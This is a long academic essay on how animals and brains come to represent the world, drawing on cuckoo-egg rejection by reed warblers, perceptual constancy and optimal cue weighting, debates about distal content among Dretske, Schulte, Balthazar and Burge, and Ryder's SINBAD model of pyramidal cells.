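A further experiment with 32 pairs tested whether those pairs were responding simply to having seen a cuckoo twice. Some pairs saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest, while others saw a cuckoo once at their own nest and once next door. The pairs that had seen one next door again rejected more eggs. The results of the two experiments agree, but they included only 22 rejections in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

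Thorogood and Davies offer the sensible explanation that seeing both a hawk-like bird at the nest and a cuckoo nearby is better evidence than either sighting alone. The bird at the nest may really be a hawk, and cuckoos sometimes visit a nest without laying in it. A cuckoo nearby may not have found this nest.

These experiments are also dissociation tests, although the experimenters designed them for another purpose. No cuckoo laid any of the eggs, and in the neighbour experiments the spotted egg was the pair's own. Every warbler that threw one out was misled by its cues. These mistakes show that the bird has no other way to tell where an egg came from, though a good forgery can fool a person in the same way.

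### Recognising an egg and keeping it

A warbler may notice a strange egg and still keep it. Lindholm watched nests at Llangorse Lake, where no cuckoo had parasitised any of 329 nests on record, and at Pannel Valley in England, where parasitism was very rare. Some birds gripped the reeds and hammered at the model egg, up to a hundred times in half an hour, but birds that pecked at the model were no more likely to reject it than to keep it. At Wicken Fen, by contrast, birds that pecked at a model went on to reject it.

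Resin is hard to break, so the birds that kept the egg might have tried to get rid of it and failed. Lindholm therefore painted some of the warblers' own eggs brown, and the Llangorse birds rejected these more often than the resin models. Hardness evidently mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models at Wicken Fen were just as hard. She concludes that the birds at both sites can recognise odd eggs about equally well but differ in how much effort they will make to get rid of them. Showing the Llangorse birds a stuffed cuckoo made no difference, even when she also displayed one in the reedbed for several hours a day and played cuckoo calls. She suggests they may not have treated the stuffed cuckoo as a real bird.

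Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, review similar findings in other species and argue that biologists have often wrongly treated acceptance as a failure of recognition. They also explain how a bird might recognise an odd egg. It could pick out the egg that differs most from the rest of the clutch, or compare each egg with a template, a stored standard of what its own eggs look like. Most hosts seem to rely on a template, and many seem to learn it. In the great reed warbler, a close relative of the reed warbler, young breeders accept more foreign eggs than experienced females. Learning is risky because a bird whose first clutch includes a parasite's egg may learn to treat that egg as normal.

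A bird can change its template, which is its standard for its own eggs, or its threshold, which is how far an egg can differ from that standard before the bird rejects it. Great reed warblers that had already encountered a badly matching egg were more likely to reject a closer match later in the same breeding attempt. Ruiz-Raya and Soler interpret this as a stricter threshold. They also describe a cruder rule in some thrushes, which reject browner eggs rather than the eggs that differ most from their own. Great reed warblers seem to use a one-sided colour rule too. A bird can therefore learn a good deal about eggs and still use colour rather rigidly.

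### Sterelny's hostile environments

Kim Sterelny used the reed warbler as an example in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), a book about how minds capable of belief could have evolved from simpler control systems. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, sets out the theory clearly before criticising its treatment of desire. The theory starts with the detection system, which links one environmental cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hair cells on its body register a gust of air, which may come from a striking toad. Spurrett doubts that any real animal is quite so simple but finds the idealisation useful.

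Detection systems work well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues correspond reliably to the things that matter to the animal. In a translucent environment the correspondence is complicated, so one important thing can go with many different cues. Sterelny calls an environment hostile when other organisms add to the confusion because they benefit from it. For example, some predators imitate the flashes of a firefly's potential mate and eat the fireflies that fly towards them.

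An animal can cope by using several cues to track a single feature of its environment, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. He suggests that a warbler takes account of an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. The frog also uses several visual features, but the warbler's cues can vary independently. For example, a cuckoo in the reeds is evidence about who laid an egg, even though it doesn't change how the egg looks.

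Besides robust tracking, which concerns a system's inputs, Sterelny describes "response breadth", the ability to respond in more than one way to what an animal has registered. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it, or keep feeding more watchfully. An animal with both robust tracking and response breadth can have decoupled representations, which track some part of the world without having the function of producing any particular behaviour. Sterelny thinks these states are similar enough to beliefs to justify the comparison.

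The warbler's egg discrimination is his example of robust tracking, but it is less clear whether any of the bird's states are decoupled. Learning of a cuckoo next door can lead a pair to mob and can make it more likely to reject an egg, which looks like some response breadth. But if one estimate of the danger drove both defences, we might expect the pairs that mobbed to also reject eggs. Thorogood and Davies checked 18 pairs that had encountered the neighbour's cuckoo first and found that 2 of the 10 that mobbed rejected an egg, compared with 3 of the 8 that didn't mob. The sample is too small to rule out a common estimate, but the result doesn't support one.

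Sterelny also conjectures that selection can favour a tracking mechanism that makes more mistakes, provided they do little harm, but only if the mechanism serves a particular behaviour. When a state can guide many behaviours, the harm from a mistake varies with the behaviour, and accuracy becomes more valuable. The threshold rule suggests that, for special-purpose mechanisms, how common each situation is matters as well as how much harm each mistake does. A minor mistake that a bird could make at nearly every nest can do more total harm than a serious one it can rarely make.

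### Three criticisms

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, agrees that decoupling was an important step but doubts that response breadth is the right test for it. Sterelny's example was a vervet monkey that notices an eagle and then hides, prepares to fight or merely becomes more alert. Perhaps the monkey is registering "eagle about to strike", "eagle some way off" and "eagle far away", each of which has its own fixed response. In that case, none of these representations is decoupled from behaviour. Sterelny replies, as Papineau reports it, that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but proposes a stricter test, on which a representation is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motives. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree might climb it when hungry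 and lie under it when hot.

The frog probably fails this test, because separate visual pathways guide its prey-catching and its avoidance of obstacles. Papineau thinks rats may well pass, since they can learn what outcome an action produces and then perform the action only when they want that outcome. The case for the warbler is weak, because mobbing a cuckoo and ejecting an egg both protect the brood, and none of the experiments shows a warbler using what it has registered about cuckoos for an unrelated purpose.

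Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, objects more broadly that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, fails to capture what is distinctive about belief-like states. He argues that, properly understood, it occurs throughout the multicellular animals. If so, it can't explain what a person has that a warbler lacks. The objection applies less to Papineau's version because that version excludes animals that use each kind of information for only one end.

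In *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, Stich (2004) asks what Sterelny's theory contributes to the dispute about whether beliefs exist. Philosophers who deny that beliefs exist have not usually argued that people lack decoupled representations, a category Sterelny was the first to describe clearly. Stich charitably suggests that Sterelny found and solved a new problem, that of how such representations could have evolved.

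Stich also observes that Sterelny discusses representation and content throughout the book but addresses what they are only in its last few pages. Sterelny says there that no single natural relation connects every representation to what it is about. He thinks this need not discredit our talk of beliefs, just as it would not discredit biology if "species" meant one thing for plants and another for animals. Stich finds the comparison too quick and asks what a naturalistic account of content would have to achieve.

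Robust tracking doesn't by itself determine what the warbler represents. We can describe the bird as following cuckoos' eggs through several cues, but we can equally describe it as responding to odd-looking eggs when cuckoos have been about. Choosing between those descriptions requires a further principle, such as Papineau's appeal to the condition under which the behaviour succeeds. Throwing out an egg usually helps the warbler only if the egg is foreign, which favours "cuckoo's egg" over "odd egg".

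### Hard and soft detectors

In *Concepts as soft detectors* (2016), Paweł Grabarczyk approaches similar cases through the philosophy of perception. He starts from the common idea that some perception is direct and some depends on concepts. Philosophers disagree about where direct perception ends, which Grabarczyk calls the division problem. Some think perceiving abstract or general properties requires concepts, while others point to causal properties or to properties of properties. He adds a distribution problem about how widespread indirect perception is and whether creatures without language can have it.

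He proposes that a kind of mechanism plays the role that concepts were supposed to play in perception. A hard detector reacts to a specific target because of how it is built and where it sits in the system. A soft detector is a "dynamic categorization device" that flexibly uses data from hard detectors, so that the system can react selectively to a property that none of the hard detectors can detect. In a warbler, cells that respond to colour or contrast would be hard detectors, and a soft detector, if the bird has one, would use their output to pick out cuckoos' eggs.

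This makes both problems more tractable. The line between direct and indirect perception falls where a system starts to use its detectors flexibly, and whether an animal perceives anything indirectly depends on its mechanisms rather than its language. It is hard to say how much flexibility to require. If the warbler only has to respond differently to the same egg when other cues change, it has a soft detector. But an engineer could get the same behaviour from fixed wiring by connecting a colour sensor and a cuckoo alarm to a switch. If the warbler must also be able to take on new cues and discard unreliable ones, it is much less clear that it has a soft detector.

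### One estimate or a movable threshold

The threshold rule shows why it is so hard to tell what the warbler has. Multiplying both sides by p/(1 − p) turns it into this:

Reject when L × p/(1 − p) > (cost of rejecting one's own egg / cost of accepting a cuckoo's).

The left-hand side is the odds that the egg is a cuckoo's. One warbler might have an internal state that corresponds to those odds and a fixed threshold for rejecting the egg. Another might have an internal state that corresponds only to how unusual the egg looks, and a threshold that falls when cuckoos are around. If both are well calibrated, they will keep and reject exactly the same eggs, because the two inequalities are equivalent, so no number of observed rejections could distinguish them. Yet it is much more natural to say that the first bird represents cuckoos' eggs, and that the second represents unusual-looking eggs and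 is sometimes less tolerant of them.

Other behaviour might help decide between the movable threshold and the estimate. The Llangorse birds are some evidence for the threshold, since they hammered at strange eggs where a cuckoo was very unlikely to have laid them, and then often kept them. They seem to have registered the oddness separately from the risk. The great reed warblers that became stricter after meeting a badly matching egg fit the estimate a little better, because a strange egg is a sign that parasites are about, but a threshold that drops after any strange egg would have the same effect. A better test would be whether finding a strange egg makes a pair readier to mob the next cuckoo. If it did, that would suggest that the bird uses both the egg and the cuckoo as evidence for a single estimate, which it can use for more than one purpose.

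There is also little sign that warblers can revise their list of cues. They can learn to mob cuckoos by watching their neighbours, and their relatives learn what their own eggs look like. But nobody in these experiments taught a warbler to associate a new sound or mark with cuckoos' eggs, or found that a cue lost its influence because it had proved unreliable. The dummy cuckoo lost its effect after the 1980s, but the rule explains this without any revision of the cues, because when p starts very low, one sighting may not raise it enough to matter.

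A warbler also can't easily learn from its mistakes about eggs. A toad that swallows a bee gets stung within seconds, but a warbler that throws out an egg never sees what would have hatched from it. The warbler may also have only one more summer to try again.

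## Seeing size and colour when conditions change

Warblers can't report what they perceive, so it is hard to find out whether they combine their cues into a single estimate. People can, and experimenters have measured in some detail how human perception combines cues. A friend walking away doesn't seem to shrink, although their image on the retina halves in height each time the distance doubles. A sheet of paper carried from a sunny garden into a dim hall still looks white, although it reflects much less light there. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, meaning that what a person perceives stays nearly the same while the stimulation of the sense organ changes.

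The light reaching the eye doesn't settle an object's size or surface colour, so the visual system has to work them out.

### From an angle to a size

Toads have size constancy too. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes an example of Peter Schulte's in which an object 1 centimetre high passes a toad. Far away, its image takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field, and close up it takes up 32 degrees, yet the toad's prey-detecting cells respond in both cases. The geometry is

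S = 2 × d × tan(θ/2),

where S is the object's size, d is its distance and θ is the angle it takes up. Schulte's object would therefore be about 29 centimetres away in the first case and 1.7 centimetres away in the second.

To recover size, a mechanism must first register the angle. The angle alone gives only the ratio of size to distance, since a dog a metre high would also take up 2 degrees from 29 metres away. The mechanism must then estimate distance from other cues, which in people include the difference between the two eyes' views, how far the eyes turn inwards, and the way parallel lines seem to converge. Finally, it must scale the angle by the distance. Any wiring that makes the response to a given angle grow with the estimated distance will have this effect, so the brain doesn't need to do trigonometry. But an error in distance causes an error in size, so if the mechanism put the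 far object at half its real distance, it would also underestimate its size by half.

Constancy is imperfect even in a healthy visual system. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, emphasise under-constancy, a systematic and predictable error in which an object's perceived size falls between its real size and the size of its image.

### Weighing one cue against another

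Distance cues often disagree slightly, and some are more reliable than others. Suppose that each cue gives an estimate that is right on average but varies randomly, and that the errors of different cues are independent. The best policy is then to take a weighted average, with each cue's weight given by

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²).

Here σ_i² is the variance of cue i, which measures how widely its estimates scatter, and the sum runs over all the cues. For two cues with weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the average is w²σ_1² + (1 − w)²σ_2². That variance is smallest when w = σ_2²/(σ_1² + σ_2²), which is the same rule in another form.

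For example, suppose the difference between the eyes' views indicates that a cup is 100 centimetres away, with a standard deviation of 10, and perspective indicates 130 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 106 centimetres. Its standard deviation is about 9, which is smaller than either cue's alone. If the cup takes up the same visual angle as a 10-centimetre-tall object at 100 centimetres, the mechanism should estimate its height as 10.6 centimetres. Now suppose that poor light raises the first standard deviation to 40. The weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined distance estimate rises to 124 centimetres, although neither cue's estimate has changed.

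*Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch* (Helbig and Ernst, 2007) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way when they judge shape. Ernst and a colleague had already tested the rule for size. In that 2002 study, four people judged which of two ridges was taller, with one second for each ridge. They saw the ridge as a pattern of dots in a mirror, which hid their right hand, and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. This setup let the experimenters make the ridge look one height and feel another, and make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

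They first measured each sense alone. Their threshold was the difference in height at which people picked the taller ridge 84 per cent of the time. For touch this was about 8.5 per cent of the standard height of 55 millimetres. For sight it rose from 4 per cent with a clear image to 20 per cent with the noisiest one. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.085²/(0.085² + 0.04²) = 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest. If a ridge looked 58 millimetres high and felt 52, it should seem about 57 millimetres high with the clear image and 53 with the noisiest.

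People's judgements were close to these predictions. Their thresholds when they used both senses were also close to the predicted values, which are lower than the threshold for either sense alone. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial and the participants got no feedback, so the weights must have changed within the one second that each ridge was present. None of the four participants noticed that the two heights ever differed.

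The evidence is limited because the experiment tested four people on one task, and the heights never differed by more than 11 per cent. The experimenters suspected that people might ignore one of the senses if the conflict were larger. They also pointed out that the brain might not need to calculate any variances. If two groups of nerve cells each respond most strongly to a particular height, and the brain multiplies their responses, the group with the sharper peak will have more influence on the result.

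This is a limited kind of flexible tracking. The participants reweighted two cues very quickly, but they had no chance to learn a new one during the experiment.

### Several routes to one snake

Learning new cues is central to Dretske's argument in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can enter the same inner state, R, by either seeing or hearing a rattlesnake. Dretske's argument also covers two signs within a single sense. Because the rat can learn further signs, no fixed list of stimuli is what R represents throughout the rat's life, so Dretske would conclude that R represents the snake.

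The conclusion doesn't follow, because a state's content can be about nearby stimuli without listing them. R might mean "a stimulus that I have learned to link with this state". That content never changes, and it covers smells the rat has not yet encountered. Garson himself comes close to it when he says that the mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the learning process recruits.

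A defender of Dretske can point to why evolution kept the learning process. Recruiting new stimuli was useful only because those stimuli tended to accompany snakes, so the snake explains the whole arrangement in a way that the stimuli don't. I think this is a good reply, but it relies on what the learning was for, and the same appeal to past benefits would favour the snake even if the rat had a fixed list of cues. The open-ended list makes the rival content less natural, but the rest of the case for the snake depends mostly on the appeal to function.

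Even if R is about something in the world, the argument doesn't determine what. Every sign of a rattlesnake is also a sign of a venomous animal and of something to avoid. The limits on what the rat can learn might help decide between these. If it readily learned to produce R in response to the smell of a very different venomous snake, "rattlesnake" would look too narrow. If it could learn only signs of rattlesnakes, even when other animals were just as dangerous in similar ways, "rattlesnake" would be more plausible.

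Dretske's argument also leaves out animals that use several cues but can't learn new ones. An animal might be born with good size constancy and keep the same distance cues all its life. Its visual states seem to be about objects as much as the rat's are, but learning can't explain why.

### Schulte's proposal and Garson's objections

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects, not light waves or retinal images. According to Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what its mechanism has the function of responding to. The theory has trouble explaining this fact because a toad's visual system responds to a worm by responding to the light from it, and it seems to have the function of responding to both.

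Schulte's solution is to require that a constancy mechanism produce the state. The toad's cells respond to an object of a certain size across many different retinal images, so the object is normally present when they fire, but no single type of image is. He adds two conditions to deal with the remaining candidates. First, the state represents its most "natural" normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one, which rules out "this image or that image or the other". Second, when several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate one.

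Garson makes three objections. The first is that the appeal to constancy is a restricted version of Dretske's idea, and that Schulte gives no reason for the restriction. Schulte and Dretske both rely on a mechanism that turns many different inputs into one inner state. But Garson takes constancy mechanisms to work within one sense, whereas Dretske's argument applies equally to a state that either sight or hearing can produce. Garson anticipates that Schulte could say he is explaining only perception, and replies that, other things being equal, a theory that explains more cases is better.

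The ridge experiment gives Garson some support, since people used sight and touch together to judge height. But combining cues within one sense may still differ in a relevant way from combining them across senses. *Combining Sensory Information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002) found that fusion of cues is mandatory within a sense but not between senses. A viewer can't recover the separate estimates from two fused visual cues, while someone who sees and feels an object can still compare what each sense indicates. Schulte might use this finding to defend treating single-sense mechanisms separately, though it would not show that only they can represent distant things.

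Garson's second objection is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. It gives the right answer, but Schulte adds it only to exclude lists of retinal images. Dretske instead points out that some animals can learn new cues, so no fixed list is enough for them. The objection seems fair up to a point. Schulte's condition has little independent support, but it also covers animals that have constancy and a fixed set of cues, which Dretske's argument does not.

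Garson's third objection concerns the imaginary insects that turn red when they eat potassium. He argues that the immediacy condition applies only to choices between properties of an object, so it doesn't address the distality problem. He would keep Dretske's solution and add it to Neander's theory.

### White paper in poor light

Balthazar raises the more basic difficulty that something in the light may stay constant whenever the perceived colour does. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light falling on it and a grey one reflects half. In light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. If the light drops to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A visual system that responded directly to these amounts would treat the white surface in dim light like the grey one in bright light.

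In one early theory of colour constancy, the system avoids this mistake by treating the brightest region as white and judging every other region by its brightness relative to that one. In both kinds of light the grey surface is half as bright as the white one, so it looks the same grey. The method needs even lighting and something white in view. If the white surface gets 3 units of light and the grey one gets 9, they send 3 and 4.5 units to the eye. The system then sees the grey surface as white and the white one as a light grey.

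On Schulte's account, the "white" state should represent the white surface because no single pattern of light is always present when that surface causes it. Balthazar replies that there is a constant pattern, since the light from the white surface is the brightest in the scene every time the mechanism gets the colour right. Being the brightest is a property of the light, not of the surface, and it meets Schulte's requirement just as well as whiteness does. The immediacy condition then favours the light, because the light is closer to the eye.

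The obvious defence is that "brightest region" is less natural than a colour because it is a relation between patches of light. Balthazar answers that some relations, such as the distance between two points, seem perfectly natural. The causes of colour are relational too. An atom absorbs light of a given energy only if that energy matches the gap between an electron's current energy level and a vacant one, and the light it doesn't absorb gives the object its colour. We could instead take the cause to be the surface's overall tendency to reflect certain wavelengths. But surfaces have that tendency for very different reasons, including their electrons' energy levels and the size and shape of microscopic structures, so the tendency may be as disjunctive as the lists Schulte wants to exclude.

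A similar point applies to size. A box on a tiled floor covers the same number of tiles however far away the viewer stands, so the ratio between the size of the box's image and the size of a tile's image stays roughly constant. The American psychologist James Gibson based his theory of how we perceive the world on such regularities. As Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) describe it, perceiving is the "direct pickup" of "invariant properties". For Schulte, however, every such invariant is another nearby candidate for what a perception represents.

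Balthazar's objection works very well against a mechanism with one simple rule, but it is less clear that it works against one that uses many cues. If a person can judge size by the tiles, by the difference between the eyes' views or by walking towards the box, the patterns of light may have in common only that they lead the visual system to the same answer. The box explains why those patterns belong together, but this description, which depends on the visual system itself, does not. Balthazar thinks more realistic mechanisms also use complex features of the light as substitutes for colour, but it doesn't follow that they all use the same feature every time.

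A smaller problem concerns history. Balthazar imagines a species whose ancestors had colour constancy but lived in unchanging light, so each colour always produced the same stimulation. Constancy would have made no difference to the ancestors' survival, so Schulte's argument would not apply to their descendants, however well they coped once the light began to vary. Balthazar accepts that Schulte could probably adjust the theory to handle this.

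### Constancy as the mark of perception

The American philosopher Tyler Burge argues that representation begins with constancy. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he claims that a sensory system perceives if and only if it has perceptual constancies. Without them, it only registers information. The bacterium that follows a magnetic field has no constancies. On Burge's view, its sensitivity to the field and the usefulness of that sensitivity can explain everything it does, so saying that it also represents safe water adds nothing to the explanation.

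Burge explains constancy by saying that perception follows "formation principles", regularities that lead from an ambiguous stimulus to the sort of cause most likely in the animal's normal surroundings. For example, tables rarely change shape as people walk round them, so the visual system represents one rigid table. The perceiver doesn't apply the principles or reason with them. Misperception happens when the actual cause is unusual.

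Burge also objects to teleosemantics in general. He argues that accuracy and biological success differ, since a prey animal that often flees from nothing may survive better than one that takes longer to judge correctly. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, agrees with Burge about bacteria but not about this. A tiger stalking a deer has to keep track of the deer's size, colour and position while the light and distance change, and few hunts would succeed if it regularly got these wrong. De Sá Pereira concludes that accuracy contributes to fitness wherever there is genuine perception. Burge can accept that accuracy is useful to the tiger and still hold that accuracy and usefulness are different standards. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, also tries to combine Burge's emphasis on constancy with a teleosemantic theory, and doubts that Burge's own position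 is coherent.

Adams and Maher challenge the claim that constancy is enough for representation. Burge thinks constancy matters because it separates an object from its effects on the perceiver, which he compares to separating reality from appearance. They reply that a retinal image is as real as the table that causes it, so a mechanism that responds to the table instead of the image is only responding to something further away. They add that the possibility of error can't be what distinguishes constancy, because shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and can occur without one, yet Burge doesn't count it as perception. They also ask why it should matter that the image varies, since a sphere, unlike a cube, has the same outline from every direction, and we surely perceive both.

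Adams and Maher also argue that a constancy mechanism can't correct itself. A person who ought to stop talking can stop, but a window that ought to be shut needs someone else to shut it. They think a system represents in its own right only if it can respond to its own inaccuracies, as the person can respond to talking too much. A mechanism that consistently underestimates the size of distant objects keeps doing so. They allow that it may be part of a larger system that does represent. Vervet monkeys might be an example if adults punish infants for false alarm calls, though the evidence for this is disputed.

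This seems too strict if applied to perception as a whole. People who put on prisms that shift their view to one side miss what they reach for, but after some practice they reach accurately again. The experimenters who tested conflicts between sight and touch shuffled the order of the conflicts to prevent this kind of adaptation. Perception and movement together can therefore correct some errors without help from other people, even if a single constancy mechanism can't.

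Others doubt that Burge has found the right boundary. De Sá Pereira notes that the philosopher Ned Block, who agrees with Burge on most points, is not convinced that genuine perception involves constancies.

### When the viewer knows better

The processes that produce constancy also produce illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal bars lie across a pair of lines that converge towards the top of the page, and the upper bar looks longer. A common explanation is that the visual system treats the converging lines as a cue to distance, as it does with railway tracks, and so scales up the bar that seems further away. The same scaling gives the right size for the sleepers on a real track.

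Measuring the bars with a ruler convinces people that they are equal, but the upper one still looks longer. Similarly, a person with a heavy cold can decide to check the date on the milk instead of trusting their nose, but this doesn't change how the milk smells to them.

Perception quickly reweighs its cues when one becomes noisy, as in the ridge experiment, and it can adapt when reaching goes wrong. But believing that a cue is misleading doesn't usually reduce its weight. We would expect this if, as Burge holds, constancy mechanisms are automatic and independent of general reasoning. Adams and Maher, however, think that scientists disagree more about this independence than he suggests. It may also matter whether the conflicting cues come from different senses. The experimenters in 2002 wondered whether people who knew that a ridge looked different from how it felt would start to ignore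 one sense, but they didn't test this.

A viewer who knows about the Ponzo illusion can still remove it by covering the converging lines. The bars then look equal because the misleading cue no longer reaches the eye.

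## A model brain cell that finds a hidden common cause

A box's size affects how the box looks from close up, but a liquid's composition may not affect how it looks, tastes or pours. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated to XYZ. People there drink it, wash in it and call it "water". Putnam argued that it isn't water, so a visitor from Earth who looked at a glass of it and thought "that's water" would be mistaken, even if nobody on either planet had discovered chemistry.

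Ryder accepts Putnam's conclusion and argues that the leading theories of content can't explain it. Someone on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth could be alike inside, and so react the same way to every liquid, yet one would be thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ. A theory based only on the thinker's internal workings and dispositions will give them the same concept.

The theory that a state represents whatever it correlates with best causes problems even without a second planet. People recognise water more reliably in good light than in general, so their "water" state correlates better with water in good light than with water. On this theory, the state therefore represents water in good light. A theorist can't exclude the light by saying that people are thinking about water and the light only helps them recognise it, because that assumes the state is about water, which the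 theory was supposed to explain. Appealing to natural selection doesn't help either, because selection favours detecting water's local signs as much as detecting water.

Perhaps people intend to refer to a kind. They might think of water as whatever underlies this look and taste, or leave it to experts to say what that is. Ryder objects that this intention requires the concept of a kind, which seems even harder to explain than the concept of water. He keeps the idea that thoughts about water refer to a kind, but replaces the intention with a biological function. If part of the brain has the function of responding to kinds as such, people can think about water without having to think about kinds in general.

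### What holds a kind together

Ryder relies on an account of kinds that the philosophers Richard Boyd, Hilary Kornblith and Ruth Millikan developed in related versions. On this account, the reason a kind's properties cluster together varies from kind to kind. For water, the reason is chemical. Cats have fur, whiskers and claws because they descend from common ancestors. Screwdrivers are alike because they do the same job, and iMacs because Apple built them to the same plan. Ryder calls whatever explains such a cluster a source of correlation. An individual can be one too, since a friend's face, voice and walk regularly occur together.

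Sources of correlation are useful for prediction. For example, someone who has recognised a cat by its whiskers can expect it to have claws. People also seem to notice clusters of correlated properties more easily than single correlations. In experiments Ryder cites, people were poor at learning that two properties went together unless the properties were striking and the correlation was nearly perfect, but they became very sensitive to correlations when several properties all went together.

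### Branches that train each other

Pyramidal cells make up 70 to 80 per cent of the nerve cells in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Each has several main branches, called dendrites, and receives thousands of connections from other cells. The branches pass activity to the cell body, which combines it into one output. In *SINBAD* (short for "Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites"), Favorov and Ryder (2004) suggest that these branches find different combinations of their separate inputs that are correlated with each other.

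In the model, each branch adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's output as every other branch does. This is hard because the branches mostly have different inputs. Suppose that one branch receives signals only from a green-ball detector and another only from a whistle detector. A green ball and a whistle may occasionally turn up together, but no adjustment will make the two branches match every time. If the first branch also has a beak detector and the second a feather detector, the branches can match by relying on those instead, because birds have both beaks and feathers.

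Kursun (2004), in *Sinbad Automation Of Scientific Process*, sets out the learning rule for a cell with two branches, following a 2001 paper by Ryder and Favorov. Each branch is a small network with a middle layer of units. If a_i is the signal from input i, and w_ih is the strength of its connection to unit h, the unit's activity is

H_h = tanh(Σ_i w_ih a_i),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output of branch d is a weighted sum of the activities of its units,

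D_d = Σ_h v_h H_h,

and the cell's output is A = D_1 + D_2. The model then calculates a training signal T for the cell and an error δ_d for each branch:

T = A − αĀ + β(A − Ā)

δ_d = T − 2D_d.

Here Ā is the cell's average output, and α and β are scaling factors. Each v_h changes by μ × H_h × δ_d, where μ sets the speed of learning. Backpropagation also passes the error back through the branch to adjust the w_ih.

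Without the terms in α and β, T is D_1 + D_2. The error is then D_2 − D_1 for branch 1 and D_1 − D_2 for branch 2, so each branch moves towards the other. A simplified cell with no middle layer shows this effect. Each connection changes by μ times its input signal times its branch's error. In this example, μ is 0.25, each signal is 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise, and the first row gives the invented starting strengths.

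| Encounter | Beak (branch 1) | Ball (branch 1) | Feathers (branch 2) | Whistle (branch 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ball | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bird | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Whistle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

On the first encounter, branch 1 produces 0.6 and branch 2 produces 0.2. The errors are −0.4 and 0.4, so the beak connection loses 0.1 and the feather connection gains 0.1. When the ball appears alone, branch 2 produces nothing, and the ball connection loses a quarter of its strength. If this continues, the beak and feather connections will both settle at 0.4, and the other two will fade away.

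The extra terms correct a flaw in the simplified rule. Two branches that never respond to anything match perfectly, and the cell will drift towards this useless state if it is often shown birds with their beaks hidden. Each time, the feathers produce an error that weakens the feather connection, and the next complete bird then weakens the beak connection too. The β term counteracts this by pushing the cell's output away from its average, and β grows when the output varies too little. The α term keeps the average close to zero.

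The middle layer lets a branch respond to combinations of properties. Ryder describes a cell in which one branch has detectors for birds and George Washington, and the other has detectors for roundness and silveriness. No two of these properties reliably go together. But "a bird or Washington, and not both" goes with "round and silvery", because American quarters traditionally have Washington on one side and an eagle on the other. A cell whose branches learned these two combinations would respond to quarters.

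Kursun tested the model by mixing a picture of bushes and grass separately with two pictures made of random greys. The scene was invisible in both mixtures. Each pixel in a mixture had the value m = r + s − 2rs, where r and s are the values of that pixel in the random picture and the scene, between 0 and 1. Pixel by pixel, one branch received the first random picture and its mixture, and the other branch received the second random picture and its mixture. Although the cell never received the scene itself, its output came to match the scene closely. Several standard methods for finding hidden factors failed to recover the scene.

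The result depended on how Kursun divided the inputs. If we rewrite each value x as u = 1 − 2x, the mixing formula becomes multiplication, with u_m = u_r × u_s, so each branch can recover the scene by dividing its mixture by its random picture. Suppose we swap the mixtures, so that each branch gets one random picture and the mixture made from the other. If each branch multiplies its two inputs, both get the product of the two random pictures and the scene. The branches could then match perfectly while the cell responded to a combination of all three, rather than to one of the separate causes behind its inputs.

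In the cortex, most of a cell's inputs would come from other cortical cells, so a cell tuned to tigers could respond when other cells detected a twitching tail or a footprint. The cell could start with a few inputs that occurred together and add others that fit with them, and a branch would learn to ignore an input that was consistently missing. This is flexible tracking, and it includes a way to drop bad cues, which Dretske's argument about the kangaroo rat lacked.

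### From tuning to content

The learning rule doesn't by itself show that a cell represents birds rather than beaks and feathers. To argue that the cell represents birds, Ryder starts with ordinary models and maps. A map of Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, might also happen to fit Blow-me-down in Newfoundland, but it represents only Oconomowoc, because that is the place it is supposed to fit.

Ryder then imagines a machine that makes a mould of any object put into it, shrinks the mould and fills it with a substance that hardens. Its general function is to copy the shape of whatever goes in. If an aeroplane goes in, the result is a model of that aeroplane, even if nobody intended to model it in particular. The model doesn't represent the density of each part of the aeroplane, even if the densities happen to correspond, because the machine works by copying shape. If a rock falls in through the exit and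 leaves a lump, the result is a faulty model of the aeroplane.

On Ryder's account, evolution made the cortex a machine of this general type, but one that copies regularities instead of shapes. Its cells come to vary together as things in the world do. They predict so well because each tunes to a source of correlation, which can be recognised in many ways. Ryder infers that natural selection favoured the arrangement for this reason, and that each cell therefore has the function of corresponding to a source. Which source a cell represents depends on its history. *Neurosemantics* (2002), Ryder's dissertation, identifies it as the source responsible for the cell's tuning.

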